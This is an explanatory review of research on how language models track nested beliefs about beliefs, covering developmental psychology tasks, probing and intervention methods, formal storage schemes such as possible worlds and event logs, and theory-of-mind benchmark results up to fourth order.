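# How language models represent nested beliefs: what one character thinks another believes

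## Nested beliefs and the tools for looking inside a model

A nested belief is a belief about another belief, such as what Ann thinks Ben thinks about where a key is. Psychologists study the ability to attribute nested beliefs as part of theory of mind, the capacity to work out what other people believe, want and intend. Large language models answer some questions about nested beliefs correctly and fail others. Researchers have begun to examine models whose internal workings are open to inspection, to find out whether a model keeps an internal record of what one character thinks another believes or reaches its answers by some simpler method. Most of the direct evidence on nested beliefs comes from a few 2025 and 2026 preprints on a few open models.

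### Beliefs about beliefs

A belief is an attitude towards a proposition. In an example from *Verbal Perceptual Prompts Facilitate Children’s Sensitivity to False Beliefs*, "The toy is in Box 1" is a proposition, and "A believes the toy is in Box 1" reports A's belief. The belief is false if the toy is somewhere else, although it seems as true to A as any other belief. Experimenters prefer to test false beliefs because, when every character is right, a child or a model can answer any question about what somebody thinks by reporting where the toy is.

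The order of a question is the number of belief verbs in it that belong to characters, so "Where is the key?" has order zero. A first-order question asks what one character believes about the world. A second-order question asks what one character believes about another's belief, as in "John thinks that Mary thinks X", the form that *A Second Look at Second-Order Belief Attribution in Autism* (Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan, 1994) uses. Psychologists call second order and above "higher-order".

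Not everyone counts this way. Hayashi's Japanese-language review, *「心の理論」の二次的信念に関わる再帰的な心的状態の理解とその機能*, traces the rule to the psychologists Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer and contrasts it with that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who also counts the mental state of the person answering. If a child knows that John thinks the van is in the park, Perner and Wimmer call this first-order attribution, while Dennett calls the child a second-order system. Dennett's number is always one higher, so a "fourth-order" result in one field may be "third-order" in another.

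Perner and Wimmer introduced the standard second-order test in 1985. An ice-cream seller tells Mary that he will stay in the park all afternoon, and she goes home for money. He then tells John that he is moving to the church. On the way there, he passes Mary's window and tells her too, but John does not know this. Later John hears that Mary has gone out to buy ice cream, and children are asked where he thinks she went. The right answer is the park. According to Hayashi, 66% of six-year-olds and 94% of nine-year-olds answered correctly in the most favourable conditions.

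Researchers have long disputed whether the nesting itself makes nested-belief tasks hard. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan describe a simpler task on which almost half of a sample of preschoolers gave the right second-order answer and could justify it. They conclude that the demands of following the story hold children back, and that children don't need a new concept. Hayashi still sees second-order belief lagging one or two years behind first-order belief, and thinks that acquiring a recursive concept explains the lag more naturally than task difficulty alone. Tests of language models have the same problem, because deeper questions often come with longer stories and always use more complex sentences.

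### The key in the drawer

A shorter plot has the same structure. Ann and Ben put a key in the drawer together. Ben leaves the room, and Ann moves the key to the box. Ben watches through the window without her knowing.

| Question | Belief chain | Order | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the key? | none | 0 | box |
| Where does Ann think the key is? | [Ann] | 1 | box |
| Where does Ben think the key is? | [Ben] | 1 | box |
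| Where does Ann think Ben thinks the key is? | [Ann, Ben] | 2 | drawer |
| Where does Ben think Ann thinks the key is? | [Ben, Ann] | 2 | box |

The belief chain lists the characters in the order the question names them, and swapping two names can change the answer. By the end of the story, Ann and Ben both correctly believe that the key is in the box, but Ann wrongly thinks Ben believes it is in the drawer. A reader who recorded only where the key is and where each character thinks it is would write "box" three times and never record the correct answer, "drawer".

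The plot doesn't give enough information to answer a question one level deeper: where does Ben think Ann thinks Ben thinks the key is? The answer is the drawer if Ben realises that Ann did not notice him at the window, and the box if he assumes that she saw him. Stories used for deeply nested questions need to specify such details. The number of events that matter to a question need not equal its order.

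The wrong answer to the [Ann, Ben] question, "box", does not reveal why someone gave it, because reporting reality, Ann's belief or Ben's belief would all produce it. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, addressed this problem using a nearly identical story about a brother, a sister and a piece of chocolate. In their version, the mother later moves the chocolate to a third place while both siblings are away, so reporting reality gives a different wrong answer from reporting a sibling's own belief. Of 72 children aged five and six, only 17% answered correctly. Among the wrong answers, 65% matched a first-order belief and 29% matched reality. Most of the children who failed had therefore considered what a sibling believed, but not what one sibling thought the other believed. This version still does not show whose first-order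 belief a child reported, since the brother and sister believe the same thing.

### How a transformer carries a story forward

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer reads a token's vector, computes something and adds the result to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and every token position has its own.

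Each layer has many attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at a later token and a key vector at each earlier token. When the dot product of the query and a key is high, the head copies information from that earlier token's residual stream into the later one's. Other components in each layer work on one position at a time. At the end of the text, the model uses the last token's residual stream after the final layer to predict the next word, which is the model's answer if the text ends with a question.

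Information flows only forward through the text, and this restriction matters for nested beliefs. When the model processes the word "box" in the key story, it has not yet reached the clause about the window, so nothing at that position can reflect what Ben saw. The model has to combine the key's move with Ben's watching at some later token. The question also comes after the story, so the model can't use it while processing the story. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, suggest that this is why it helps a model to store useful information at particular tokens of the story, labelled so that attention can find it once a question arrives. On reaching the end of the story, a model could in principle work out what Ann thinks Ben thinks before seeing any question. It could also store the relevant facts and combine them only when asked. Both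 strategies can produce the same answers, so distinguishing them requires examining the model's internal computations.

### What answers can establish

The easiest evidence to collect is the model's output. It is the only evidence outsiders can get for commercial models whose weights (the numbers set during training) are not public.

A correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. In the key story, "drawer" is the first place mentioned, so a model could get the [Ann, Ben] question right every time by naming the first place, without tracking Ann or Ben at all. A matched story can test for this rule. Its wording is almost the same, but Ann looks up and sees Ben at the window, so the right answer becomes "box" while the rule still gives "drawer".

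In all the items in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) randomise the order of the clauses, to expose a model that repeats the last colour it read, and mention two colours, so that a model cannot succeed by copying the only one available. One of their checks shows how much the second colour matters. In their second-order items, Ben believes that a cup is blue, Anna knows that it is red, and the model must complete a sentence about what Anna thinks Ben thinks. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.94 on a variant that mentioned a single colour. With both colours present it scored 0.28, well below the 0.50 expected from guessing between them, because the true colour was pulling its answers towards reality.

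Wrong answers can mislead in the other direction, by making a model seem less able than it is. Steele and colleagues found that base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, failed plain questions about the actual colour because they favoured whatever came last. The models answered correctly when given a few worked examples before the question, which showed that they could do the task.

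### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) provide a clear example of probing for first-order belief. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, with or without Noor seeing. The story is followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." The researchers feed the text to Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and record the output of every attention head at the last token. They label each example with whether the statement is true from Noor's point of view and whether it is true from the point of view of an all-knowing observer.

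For each head they then fit a logistic regression,

p = σ(w · x + b),

where x is the head's activation, w and b are the numbers the probe learns, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe predicts the labels of examples it did not train on better than chance, the property is decodable from that head. The probe is deliberately simple. A powerful classifier might work out the barista's belief for itself from raw facts about the story, whereas a linear one can do little more than weigh up what is already laid out in the activations.

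The choice of stories matters as much as the choice of classifier. If Noor sees the swap in every training story, her label and the observer's label always agree, so a probe could score perfectly by tracking only what is true in the story. Nested beliefs require even more careful stories, because a probe for what Ann thinks Ben thinks proves little unless that belief sometimes differs from the key's actual location, from Ann's own belief and from Ben's actual belief.

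Even a well-designed probe shows only that a model's activations contain the information, and much of what they contain never influences what the model writes next. Zhu and colleagues note that decoding a belief with their probes does not show whether it contributes to the model's reasoning, so they also altered the activations. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, since it may be at another token or in a form that no linear classifier can read.

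### Interventions

Researchers test whether an internal state affects a model's answer by changing the state and checking whether the answer changes. The most common method is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, an original and a counterfactual, then copies some activations from the counterfactual run into the original run at a chosen token and layer and lets the rest of the computation proceed.

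Suppose the original is the key story, where the answer to the [Ann, Ben] question is "drawer". In the counterfactual, the key goes from a cupboard to a bag and Ann does notice Ben at the window, so the answer is "bag". We then copy the residual stream of the last token from the counterfactual run into the original run. If the answer becomes "bag", the copied state already contained the finished word. If the answer becomes "box", which is wrong in both runs, that would suggest the state held something more abstract, such as "the second place mentioned", which the model then looked up in the original story.

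Such predictions are unlikely to come true by accident, and Prakash and colleagues organise much of their study around them. They first write down a hypothetical algorithm for tracking beliefs, then make the same swap in the algorithm and in the model. The proportion of cases in which the two give the same output is called interchange intervention accuracy. Their experiments use 80 samples that the model already answers correctly, which is sensible for studying how it succeeds but provides little evidence about what happens when it gets a question wrong.

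A residual stream carries many things at once, so copying the whole vector is a blunt test. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the part that matters. It learns a small subspace, a handful of directions among thousands, and swaps only the component of the activation that lies in it:

h′ = h + P(d − h).

Here h is the original activation, d is the counterfactual or "donor" activation, and P is the projection onto the learned subspace. The model stays frozen while training adjusts the subspace so that the swap changes the model's answer to the donor's value as reliably as possible. Steele and colleagues illustrate the method with two items. Anna believes a cup is blue in one and red in the other. When they copy a single slice of internal state from the red item into the blue one, the model answers "red".

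DAS may find a subspace that flips the answer in a way the model never does on its own, because it searches thousands of dimensions and is optimized only to flip the answer. Steele and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing 2025 work by Sutter and others, and say that such a subspace can be "an expressive fit" with no role in the model's own mechanism.

Their defences vary in strength. They keep the map linear, which limits what the search can fit, and they compare each effect with that of a random subspace, which rules out that any subspace of the same size would work. Neither precaution shows that the model uses the subspace. Effects that the subspace was not trained to produce are more persuasive. If two kinds of question rely on the same mechanism, a subspace trained on one should also control the other. But this test has a loophole too, because a subspace that held only "the next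 word is red" would work for any question with a colour for an answer. The most direct check is to remove the subspace from an ordinary run, with no donor involved, and see whether the model loses the ability. Steele and colleagues report a test of this kind for part of their mechanism. They also acknowledge that their items come from a small set of templates, so success on held-out items does not guarantee that the same subspace would work on ordinary prose.

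Researchers can also block attention between two tokens. In chosen layers, they set the weight that the later token gives to the earlier one to zero, so no information passes directly between them. If the model then fails the question, the answer depended on that path. If it still answers correctly, the path may be irrelevant, or the same information may have arrived through a third token. Blocking too much attention can damage the model in general, so researchers need to show that it can still answer other questions about the same story.

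### What "represents a belief" means

Here, a model represents Ann's belief about Ben's belief if some internal state carries the content Ann attributes to Ben ("drawer"), and changing that state changes the model's answers about Ann and Ben as predicted. A probe alone supports only the claim that the state carries this content.

Whether the model itself believes anything is a separate question from whether it represents characters' beliefs. Philosophers have proposed conditions for calling an internal state a belief of the system that contains it, including accuracy, coherence and use. Steele and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether their findings meet these conditions. The field's vocabulary can obscure the distinction. Zhu and colleagues describe activations that track the all-knowing observer's view as reflecting the model's "own belief status", but the same activations could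 be described more plainly as representing what is true in the story.

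## What a nested question requires a model to keep apart

With only two characters, Ann and Ben, there are two belief chains at any order. At order two these are [Ann, Ben] and [Ben, Ann], and at order three they are [Ann, Ben, Ann] and [Ben, Ann, Ben]. With a third character, there are two possible characters at each step after the first, so the number of chains doubles with each order. A model must distinguish these chains to answer questions about all of them correctly. We can compare several ways it could do this before looking inside any model.

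### Counting belief chains

Any of n characters can come first in a chain. Each later place can go to anyone except the character just named, so the number of chains of order k is

n(n − 1)^(k − 1).

Four characters give 4 chains at order one, 12 at order two, 36 at order three and 108 at order four, for a total of 160. Order five would add 324. These counts cover a single fact, such as where the key is, and a second hidden object would double them.

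The formula leaves out chains in which one name comes twice in a row. If people know their own minds, "Ann thinks Ann thinks the key is in the box" adds nothing to "Ann thinks the key is in the box". Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, explicitly assume this. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, derive it for their method, which builds a character's perspective from a story. Rebuilding Ann's perspective from the result changes nothing. They connect the property to KD45, a standard logic of belief, which describes idealised people who never contradict themselves and always know what they do and do not believe.

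A name can still come back later in the chain, as Ben's does in [Ben, Ann, Ben]. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, also rule this out, so each character can appear only once. Four characters then give 24 chains at order three instead of 36, and none at order five.

Most of these chains have the same answer. If four people watch the key go into the drawer together and nothing else happens, the answer for all 160 chains is "drawer". Secrets, absences and lies make the answers differ, and a good storage scheme should be designed mainly to record those differences.

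### Marking each character's role

The question itself has to survive the trip through the model. Suppose a model had one vector for Ann and another for Ben, and represented a nested question by adding up the vectors of the characters in it. Addition ignores order:

ann + ben = ben + ann.

[Ann, Ben] and [Ben, Ann] would then have the same code, even though their answers in the key story are "drawer" and "box". If later layers received only this sum about the question, they could not distinguish the two orders. More information is lost as the nesting gets deeper. For four characters with unrelated vectors, the sums coincide as follows.

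| Order | Belief chains | Different sums |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 36 | 16 |
| 4 | 108 | 19 |

Marking each character's role before adding the vectors solves this problem. Suppose Ann is (1, 0) and Ben is (0, 1), and we double the inner character's vector but leave the outer one unchanged. Then [Ann, Ben] becomes (1, 2) and [Ben, Ann] becomes (2, 1). A real model could use a different matrix for each role instead of doubling. Four characters in four possible roles need only 16 role-marked vectors, and sums of those can distinguish all 160 chains.

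A transformer receives the words in order, so it starts with more than a bare sum. At the word "Ben" in "Ann thinks Ben thinks", attention can already bring in the fact that Ann came first, but the model still has to carry that fact to wherever it looks up the answer. Prakash and colleagues describe a different kind of order code, which numbers characters in the order they appear in the story and binds each one to an object and its state. Ann appears first in the key story whichever question follows, so her number alone cannot show whether she is the outer or the inner character in the question.

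### A stored answer for every chain

The most direct scheme is to work out the answer to every chain while reading and keep them all. SymbolicToM, a program built by Sclar and colleagues, does this for a language model. It keeps a separate graph for each chain, up to a depth the user chooses. Each graph's nodes are people, objects, containers and rooms, and its edges are relations such as "is in". For each sentence of the story, the program updates a graph of the true state of the world, identifies the witnesses and then updates the graph of every chain that consists only of witnesses.

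The program turns a second-order question, such as where Bob thinks Alice thinks the celery is, into a zeroth-order one. It fetches the graph for [Bob, Alice], collects the corresponding story sentences and gives them to the language model with the question "Where is the celery?"

The program answers a question of any depth with one lookup, but its memory use grows exponentially with the maximum depth, as Sclar and colleagues note. All their experiments stop at order two. Processing each event also takes a lot of computation. If all four characters witness a move and the maximum depth is four, the program must update the answers to all 160 chains. Sclar and colleagues point out that one could save memory by reading the questions first and building only the graphs needed to answer them, but a transformer can't do this if the question comes after the story.

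Any such scheme also needs a depth limit. *E-PDDL* (2021) introduces a language for describing planning problems that involve what agents know and believe, and the language includes a field for the maximum depth of nesting. RP-MEP, one of the planners it supports, turns every nested belief into a separate fact. Without a limit, the set of facts could be infinite even with only Ann and Ben, because the chain [Ann, Ben, Ann, ...] can continue forever.

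SymbolicToM's list of witnesses is another weakness, as the key story shows. If the list for the key's move to the box contains both Ann and Ben, the program wrongly updates [Ann, Ben] to "box". If it contains only Ann, the program wrongly leaves [Ben] and [Ben, Ann] at "drawer". No flat list of witnesses gives the right answer for every chain, because it can't record that Ben saw Ann but Ann did not see Ben.

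To get correct answers for the stories on which they trained and tested small transformers, Wang and Wang use a much smaller store that does include direction. For each story, they keep one belief per character and an arrow from each character to everyone whose departure that character saw. To answer a second-order question, they check for an arrow from the first character to the second. If there is one, the answer is the second character's actual belief; otherwise, it is the first character's own belief.

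Three characters in a chain form three pairs, and each pair has either no arrow or an arrow in one of two directions. That makes 27 cases, two of them impossible, and Wang and Wang list the answer to each. For k characters the number of cases is 3^(k(k − 1)/2), or 729 at order four. The stored information therefore stays small, while the table needed to read it grows rapidly.

Their scheme also depends on people leaving once, never returning and never spying. Under those conditions, any belief Ann attributes to Ben is one that she or Ben actually holds. In the key story, neither holds the belief Ann attributes to Ben, so every arrangement of arrows would give the wrong answer for [Ann, Ben].

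### Possible worlds

Logicians represent nested beliefs with a scheme that has no depth limit. Ronald Fagin and colleagues set out the standard version in a 1995 book, and *What you get is what you see* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2019) summarises it. The scheme starts with a set of possible worlds. For each character, arrows run from every world to the worlds the character would consider possible there. Ann believes something if it holds in every world her arrows reach from the actual world. To find out what Ann thinks Ben thinks, one follows Ann's arrows from the actual world and then Ben's arrows from each world those reach.

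Three worlds are enough for the key story, provided that Ben realises Ann has not noticed him.

| World | Where the key is | Ann's arrow leads to | Ben's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| W0, the actual world | box | W1 | W0 |
| W1, where nobody watched the move | box | W1 | W2 |
| W2, where nobody moved the key | drawer | W2 | W2 |

For [Ann, Ben], Ann's arrow leads from W0 to W1 and Ben's leads from W1 to W2, where the key is in the drawer. For [Ben, Ann], Ben's arrow stays at W0 and Ann's leads to W1, so the answer is the box. [Ben, Ann, Ben] then adds Ben's arrow from W1 to W2, so the answer is the drawer. The same six arrows are enough to answer a question of order ten or one hundred. Arrows can also represent doubt. If Ann thought Ben might be at the window, she would have two arrows from W0, one to a world where he watched and one to a world where he didn't.

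The worlds have to come from somewhere. In 1998 Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Slawomir Solecki showed how to update such a model when people have different ideas about what is going on. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, use this method to model how people attribute beliefs. An action comes with a set of events that characters might take it for, and each new world pairs an old world with an event that could occur there. In symbols,

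(w, e) → (v, f) for Ann exactly when w → v and e → f for Ann.

In words, Ann considers the new pair possible if she already considered the old world v possible and would either mistake event e for event f or, if the two are the same event, recognise it.

Before Ann moves the key, one world is enough, in which the key is in the drawer and both characters know it. Representing the move takes three events: Ann moves the key while Ben watches, Ann moves it with nobody watching, and nothing happens. Ann mistakes the first event for the second. In the second, Ben is away and assumes that nothing happens. Combining the original world with each of the three events gives the three worlds in the table. *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL* (2019) represents the Sally–Anne story, the best-known first-order false-belief test, as four updates of this kind: Sally puts a marble in her basket, Sally leaves,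 Anne moves the marble unobserved, and Sally comes back.

Repeated multiplication can make the model very large. If each action involves at most e events and the story contains u actions, the final model can have up to e^u times as many worlds as the first. Ten moves like Ann's could multiply the number of worlds by up to 3^10, or 59,049. The actual number may be smaller, since some pairs are impossible and others may be duplicates. Once the model exists, the time to check a question grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the length of the question.

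Van de Pol and colleagues show that updating beliefs in this way is PSPACE-complete, which means that nobody expects a fast algorithm for every case. The problem is already NP-hard for questions with a single belief operator, and it becomes manageable when e and u are both small, even with no limit on the order. These results therefore don't support the common claim that a question's order makes it intractable. Van de Pol and colleagues add that deep questions may still be hard for people for other reasons, such as limits on working memory.

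### A log of events

The alternative is to store what happened and work out nested beliefs only when a question requires them. Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky do this in planning, where a program searches for actions that will leave agents knowing certain things. Some earlier planners generated every nested knowledge fact in advance. Hu and colleagues instead work out a nested statement when the planner needs it, from what each agent can see. They report that neither the depth of nesting nor the number of agents affected performance in their tests. Their basic rule is that an agent knows a fact exactly when the fact is true and the agent sees it. Because this rule never produces false beliefs, it can't account for Ann's mistake about Ben. To account for that mistake, a log has to keep old events and who knew about them.

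You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, give such a log a precise form. Their record of the event at time t is

E_t = V_t[π_t; Δ_t](m_t).

The value m_t is what the event conveys about the object, such as "box", whether or not it is true. The set Δ_t lists the characters whose own belief becomes m_t. The remaining part, π_t, is a chain of groups that describes who had access to this value and who knew of whose access. Within a group, everyone knows that everyone else has access, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. An arrow from one group to another means that the first observes the second's access without being observed. The log for the key story has two records.

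| Event | Groups (π) | Whose own belief changes (Δ) | Value (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ann and Ben put the key in the drawer | {Ann, Ben} | Ann, Ben | drawer |
| 2. Ann moves the key while Ben secretly watches | {Ben} → {Ann} | Ann, Ben | box |

Ben's departure has no record because it doesn't change anyone's belief about where the key is. It matters only because Ben is no longer openly with Ann during event 2.

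Two variants show why the records need so many parts. Suppose Ann later tells Ben, falsely, that the key is in a bag, and he believes her. Both take part in the conversation, so the group is {Ann, Ben}, but only Ben's own belief changes. A record that didn't separate π from Δ would show Ann believing her own lie. Or suppose Ann moves the key in front of Ben, but he misses it because he is looking at his phone. You et al. write this group as {Ann, ~Ben}, where the tilde marks someone whom others wrongly think received the information. Ann then thinks Ben thinks the key is in the box, while he still thinks it is in the drawer.

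Answering a question requires a rule for when a record supports a prefix of the question's belief chain. A record supports the one-character prefix [Ann] if Ann is in Δ. For a longer prefix, the first character must be an actual observer in the outermost group. Each later character must be in the same group as the previous one or in the next group along the arrow, and there a presumed observer counts too. With the groups {a, b} → {c}, a record supports [a, c] and [a, b, c], but not [c, a].

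The wording of this rule affects how one writes the records. Suppose Carol stands openly beside Ann during the move while Ben watches them both. The single record {Ben} → {Ann, Carol} would not support [Ann, Carol], because Ann is outside the outermost group, even though she can see that Carol saw the move. One solution is to record the move twice, once as something Ann and Carol share and once as something Ben observes.

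The search itself is simple. For each prefix, start at the latest record and go backwards until one supports it. Call its number s_j for the prefix of length j. The answer to a question of order k is the value in record s_k. The effective order is the number of different records found along the way:

r = |{s_1, ..., s_k}| ≤ k.

When r = k, every prefix has its own settling event and the question has full effective order.

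Storage now grows with the length of the story, at roughly one record per relevant event, regardless of the number of possible chains.

| Scheme | What it stores | Work at question time | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for every chain | n(n − 1)^(k − 1) answers at each order k, up to a limit | one lookup | deeper chains |
| Possible worlds | up to e^u times the initial number of worlds | a check that grows polynomially with the model and the question | degrees of belief, unless one adds probabilities |
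| Event log | about one record per relevant event | at most k backward searches | uncertainty |

### The key story, worked through

For [Ann, Ben], the first prefix is [Ann], and the latest record with Ann in Δ is event 2. For the second prefix, [Ann, Ben], event 2 fails the test because Ben alone is in its outermost group, but event 1 passes because Ann and Ben share a group. The settling events are therefore 2 and 1, the effective order is two, and the answer is the value of event 1, the drawer.

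For [Ben, Ann], event 2 settles the prefix [Ben], since Ben's own belief changed when he watched the move. It also settles [Ben, Ann], since Ben is in the outermost group and Ann is in the next group along the arrow. The question has order two, but its effective order is one because the same event settles both prefixes. The answer is the box.

The chain [Ben, Ann, Ben] begins the same way, with event 2 settling the first two prefixes. The full chain also requires Ben to appear again, either in Ann's group or in a group beyond it. He is in neither in event 2, so the search continues to event 1, where Ann and Ben acted together.

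| Belief chain | Event that settles each prefix | Order | Effective order | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [Ann, Ben] | 2, 1 | 2 | 2 | drawer |
| [Ben, Ann] | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | box |
| [Ben, Ann, Ben] | 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 2 | drawer |
| [Ann, Ben, Ann] | 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | drawer |

These answers match those from the three possible worlds. They also show that a question's wording is a poor guide to how much of the story it draws on. In an example from You et al., four friends all see a cake moved for the last time, and each knows the others are watching. A fourth-order question about those friends has an effective order of one, and anyone who remembers where the cake went can answer it. You et al. also audited three published benchmarks and found that most of the questions at the highest level lacked full effective order.

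### Why stepping back through beliefs fails

The natural shortcut of taking the characters one at a time gives a wrong answer to either [Ann, Ben] or [Ben, Ann] in the key story, depending on where the second search may stop. To answer [Ann, Ben], the shortcut finds the latest event that changed Ann's own belief, then searches back from there for the latest event that changed Ben's. Event 2 changed both beliefs. If the search for Ben may stop at that same event, the shortcut gives "box", but the right answer is "drawer". Requiring a strictly earlier event corrects this answer, but the search for [Ben, Ann] then goes back to event 1 and gives "drawer" instead of "box".

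The shortcut can fail even when the two prefixes depend on different events. Suppose that after Ben has gone from the window, Ann moves the key again, from the box to a bag. Event 3 now settles [Ann], and event 1 still settles [Ann, Ben], because Ann has no idea that Ben saw anything after he left the room. The longer prefix depends on the earlier event, as the shortcut requires. But stepping back from event 3 to Ben's latest change of belief leads to event 2 and the answer "box", which is what Ben really believes rather than what Ann thinks he believes.

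The log avoids this by searching for each whole prefix, starting from the end of the story. Lei and colleagues avoid it by removing everything Ann could not observe from the story, filling the gaps by assuming that her earlier beliefs persist, and treating the result as if it were the world. They then look for Ben's perspective inside that world. Ann's version of events doesn't include Ben at the window, so his real belief can't affect the answer.

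The two approaches would make different demands on a transformer. Lei and colleagues' method has to compute Ann's perspective before Ben's, so a question of order k takes k sequential steps, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to complete them before it produces its next word. The searches through the log don't depend on one another and could in principle run in parallel, but the model would need a search term that encodes the whole chain in the right order, and records that already contain who knew of whom.

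### What effective order leaves open

Different events can give two beliefs the same content. If Ann returns the key to the drawer in the last example instead of putting it in a bag, event 3 determines her own belief, [Ann], and event 1 determines what she thinks Ben believes, [Ann, Ben]. The question has full effective order, yet a model could correctly answer "drawer" by ignoring Ben and reporting Ann's own belief, or by reporting only where the key is. You et al. treat such coincidences separately, using control questions.

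Effective order also does not measure the least work a respondent could do, as You et al. say. In their search procedure, the answer is the value in record s_k, and finding that record requires only the search for the complete chain. The searches for shorter prefixes show how the evidence is spread through the story, but skipping them would not change the answer. A fifth-order question with five settling events therefore needs no more searches than one with a single settling event, although the complete chain may take longer to check. High effective order does rule out one shortcut, which is using a single event to settle the question and all its prefixes.

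The formalism is also limited to discrete beliefs about a specified object. It cannot represent Ann being seventy per cent sure that the key is in the box, trusting Ben's word a little less than Carol's, or concluding from footprints under the window that somebody was probably standing there. You et al. leave uncertainty, degrees of trust and inference from indirect clues to later work.

The search is guaranteed to be correct only if the records are. A reader who overlooks the clause about the window would record event 2 with {Ann} in place of {Ben} → {Ann}, and leave Ben out of Δ. The search would still return the correct "drawer" for [Ann, Ben], but it would wrongly return "drawer" for [Ben] and [Ben, Ann], where the answer is the box.

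## How answers get worse as nesting deepens

Models usually do worse as questions nest beliefs more deeply, but published results differ on how much worse. On one test's fourth-order questions, models given at most an instruction to reason step by step have scored from under 20% to 85%. Part of that range comes from some models being better than others, and the rest from how researchers write the questions, present the answer choices and score the responses, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows how the test was designed.

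### Five characters and fifteen containers

Until 2023, most tests of language models stopped at second order. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) went up to fourth order. A program writes its stories, in which characters enter a room together. One after another, each character moves an object to a new container or leaves it alone, then leaves the room. Each story has one to three such chapters. In half of the stories, characters also lie, either publicly or to one other character. The five questions about each story range from one about where the object really is to one with four nested beliefs. The model chooses from 15 containers, so guessing is right about 7% of the time.

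Including lies requires extra rules, so every prompt tells the model that characters tend to lie and tend to trust someone who left the room later than they did. A model can therefore lose marks by misapplying the artificial rule about trust, even if it handles the nesting well.

GPT-4 did best of the four models tested in 2023, with 59% accuracy over all orders. Its accuracy fell from nearly perfect at order zero to somewhere above 20% at order four. The harsher measure that He and colleagues emphasise, joint accuracy, counts an answer only if the model also got every shallower question about the same story right. Joint accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero, but by definition it can never rise with order. A model with an independent 80% chance of getting each question right, regardless of depth, would have a joint accuracy of 80% at order zero and 33% at order four.

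GPT-4's second-, third- and fourth-order answers matched its first-order answer in 72%, 65% and 60% of cases. Among the correct answers, the same match occurred in only 31%, 21% and 22%. Each deeper question adds a character at the front, so the last character named is always the one the first-order question is about. GPT-4 often gave that character's belief and ignored the characters named earlier. Most of the five- and six-year-olds who failed Arslan and colleagues' chocolate story made a similar error, reporting a first-order belief.

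### What "sixth order" counted

A year later, models did much better on a different test. For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each involving three to five people. Each story comes with 20 true-or-false statements. Ten concern mental states, at levels two to six, and ten concern plain facts, to check comprehension and memory.

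| Level in the test | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested mental states | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| GPT-4, % correct | 100 | 95 | 73 | 82 | 93 |
| Flan-PaLM, % correct | 100 | 95 | 79 | 77 | 71 |
| Adults, % correct | 96 | 93 | 82 | 98 | 82 |

Street and colleagues' main finding was that GPT-4 outperformed adults at "sixth order". They count the respondent's own mental state as the first, as Dennett does, so a sixth-order statement should contain five nested states. In a recount, however, You and colleagues found that the levels also include verbs in coordinated clauses. "Ann likes the plan and Ben fears it" has two mental-state verbs, but neither sits inside the other. By the new count, the statements at levels five and six have only three or four nested states, and some of these are wishes or emotions rather than beliefs.

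GPT-4's lead over people at level six was also not statistically significant in Street and colleagues' own test. Each level has only 14 statements, which the models judged under four variations of the prompt. At level six, GPT-4 was right in 52 of 56 cases and people in 46. The only significant difference was at level five, where people did better.

Each of more than 29,000 participants judged a single statement, and Street and colleagues took the majority verdict on each statement as the human answer. The human figures are therefore not the scores of typical adults. If 60% of the people judging each statement were right, the human score would be 100%. The true-or-false format also lets a model get half of the statements right without telling true ones from false ones. LaMDA, a smaller Google model, did this by answering "true" to everything.

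You and colleagues found that the story spells out the nested state for ten of the 21 true statements with at least three nested states, so a respondent could sometimes find the answer in the text. They estimate a mean effective order of 2.0 at level six. This estimate is less certain than their figures for other tests, because the handwritten stories have no log of events and the researchers used a language model to annotate them.

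### Newer models on the old test

Hi-ToM is still in use. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives Hi-ToM results by order for nine models. Several are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with this reasoning on or off. Lei and colleagues tested stronger models on 80 questions per order and prompted them to reason step by step.

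| Model | Tested by | Order 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Gong and colleagues | 85.0 | 67.9 | 42.1 | 24.6 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Gong and colleagues | 84.6 | 66.7 | 52.9 | 37.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | Gong and colleagues | 100 | 77.5 | 60.0 | 57.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Gong and colleagues | 97.1 | 62.9 | 54.6 | 37.9 | 40.4 |
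| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Gong and colleagues | 98.8 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
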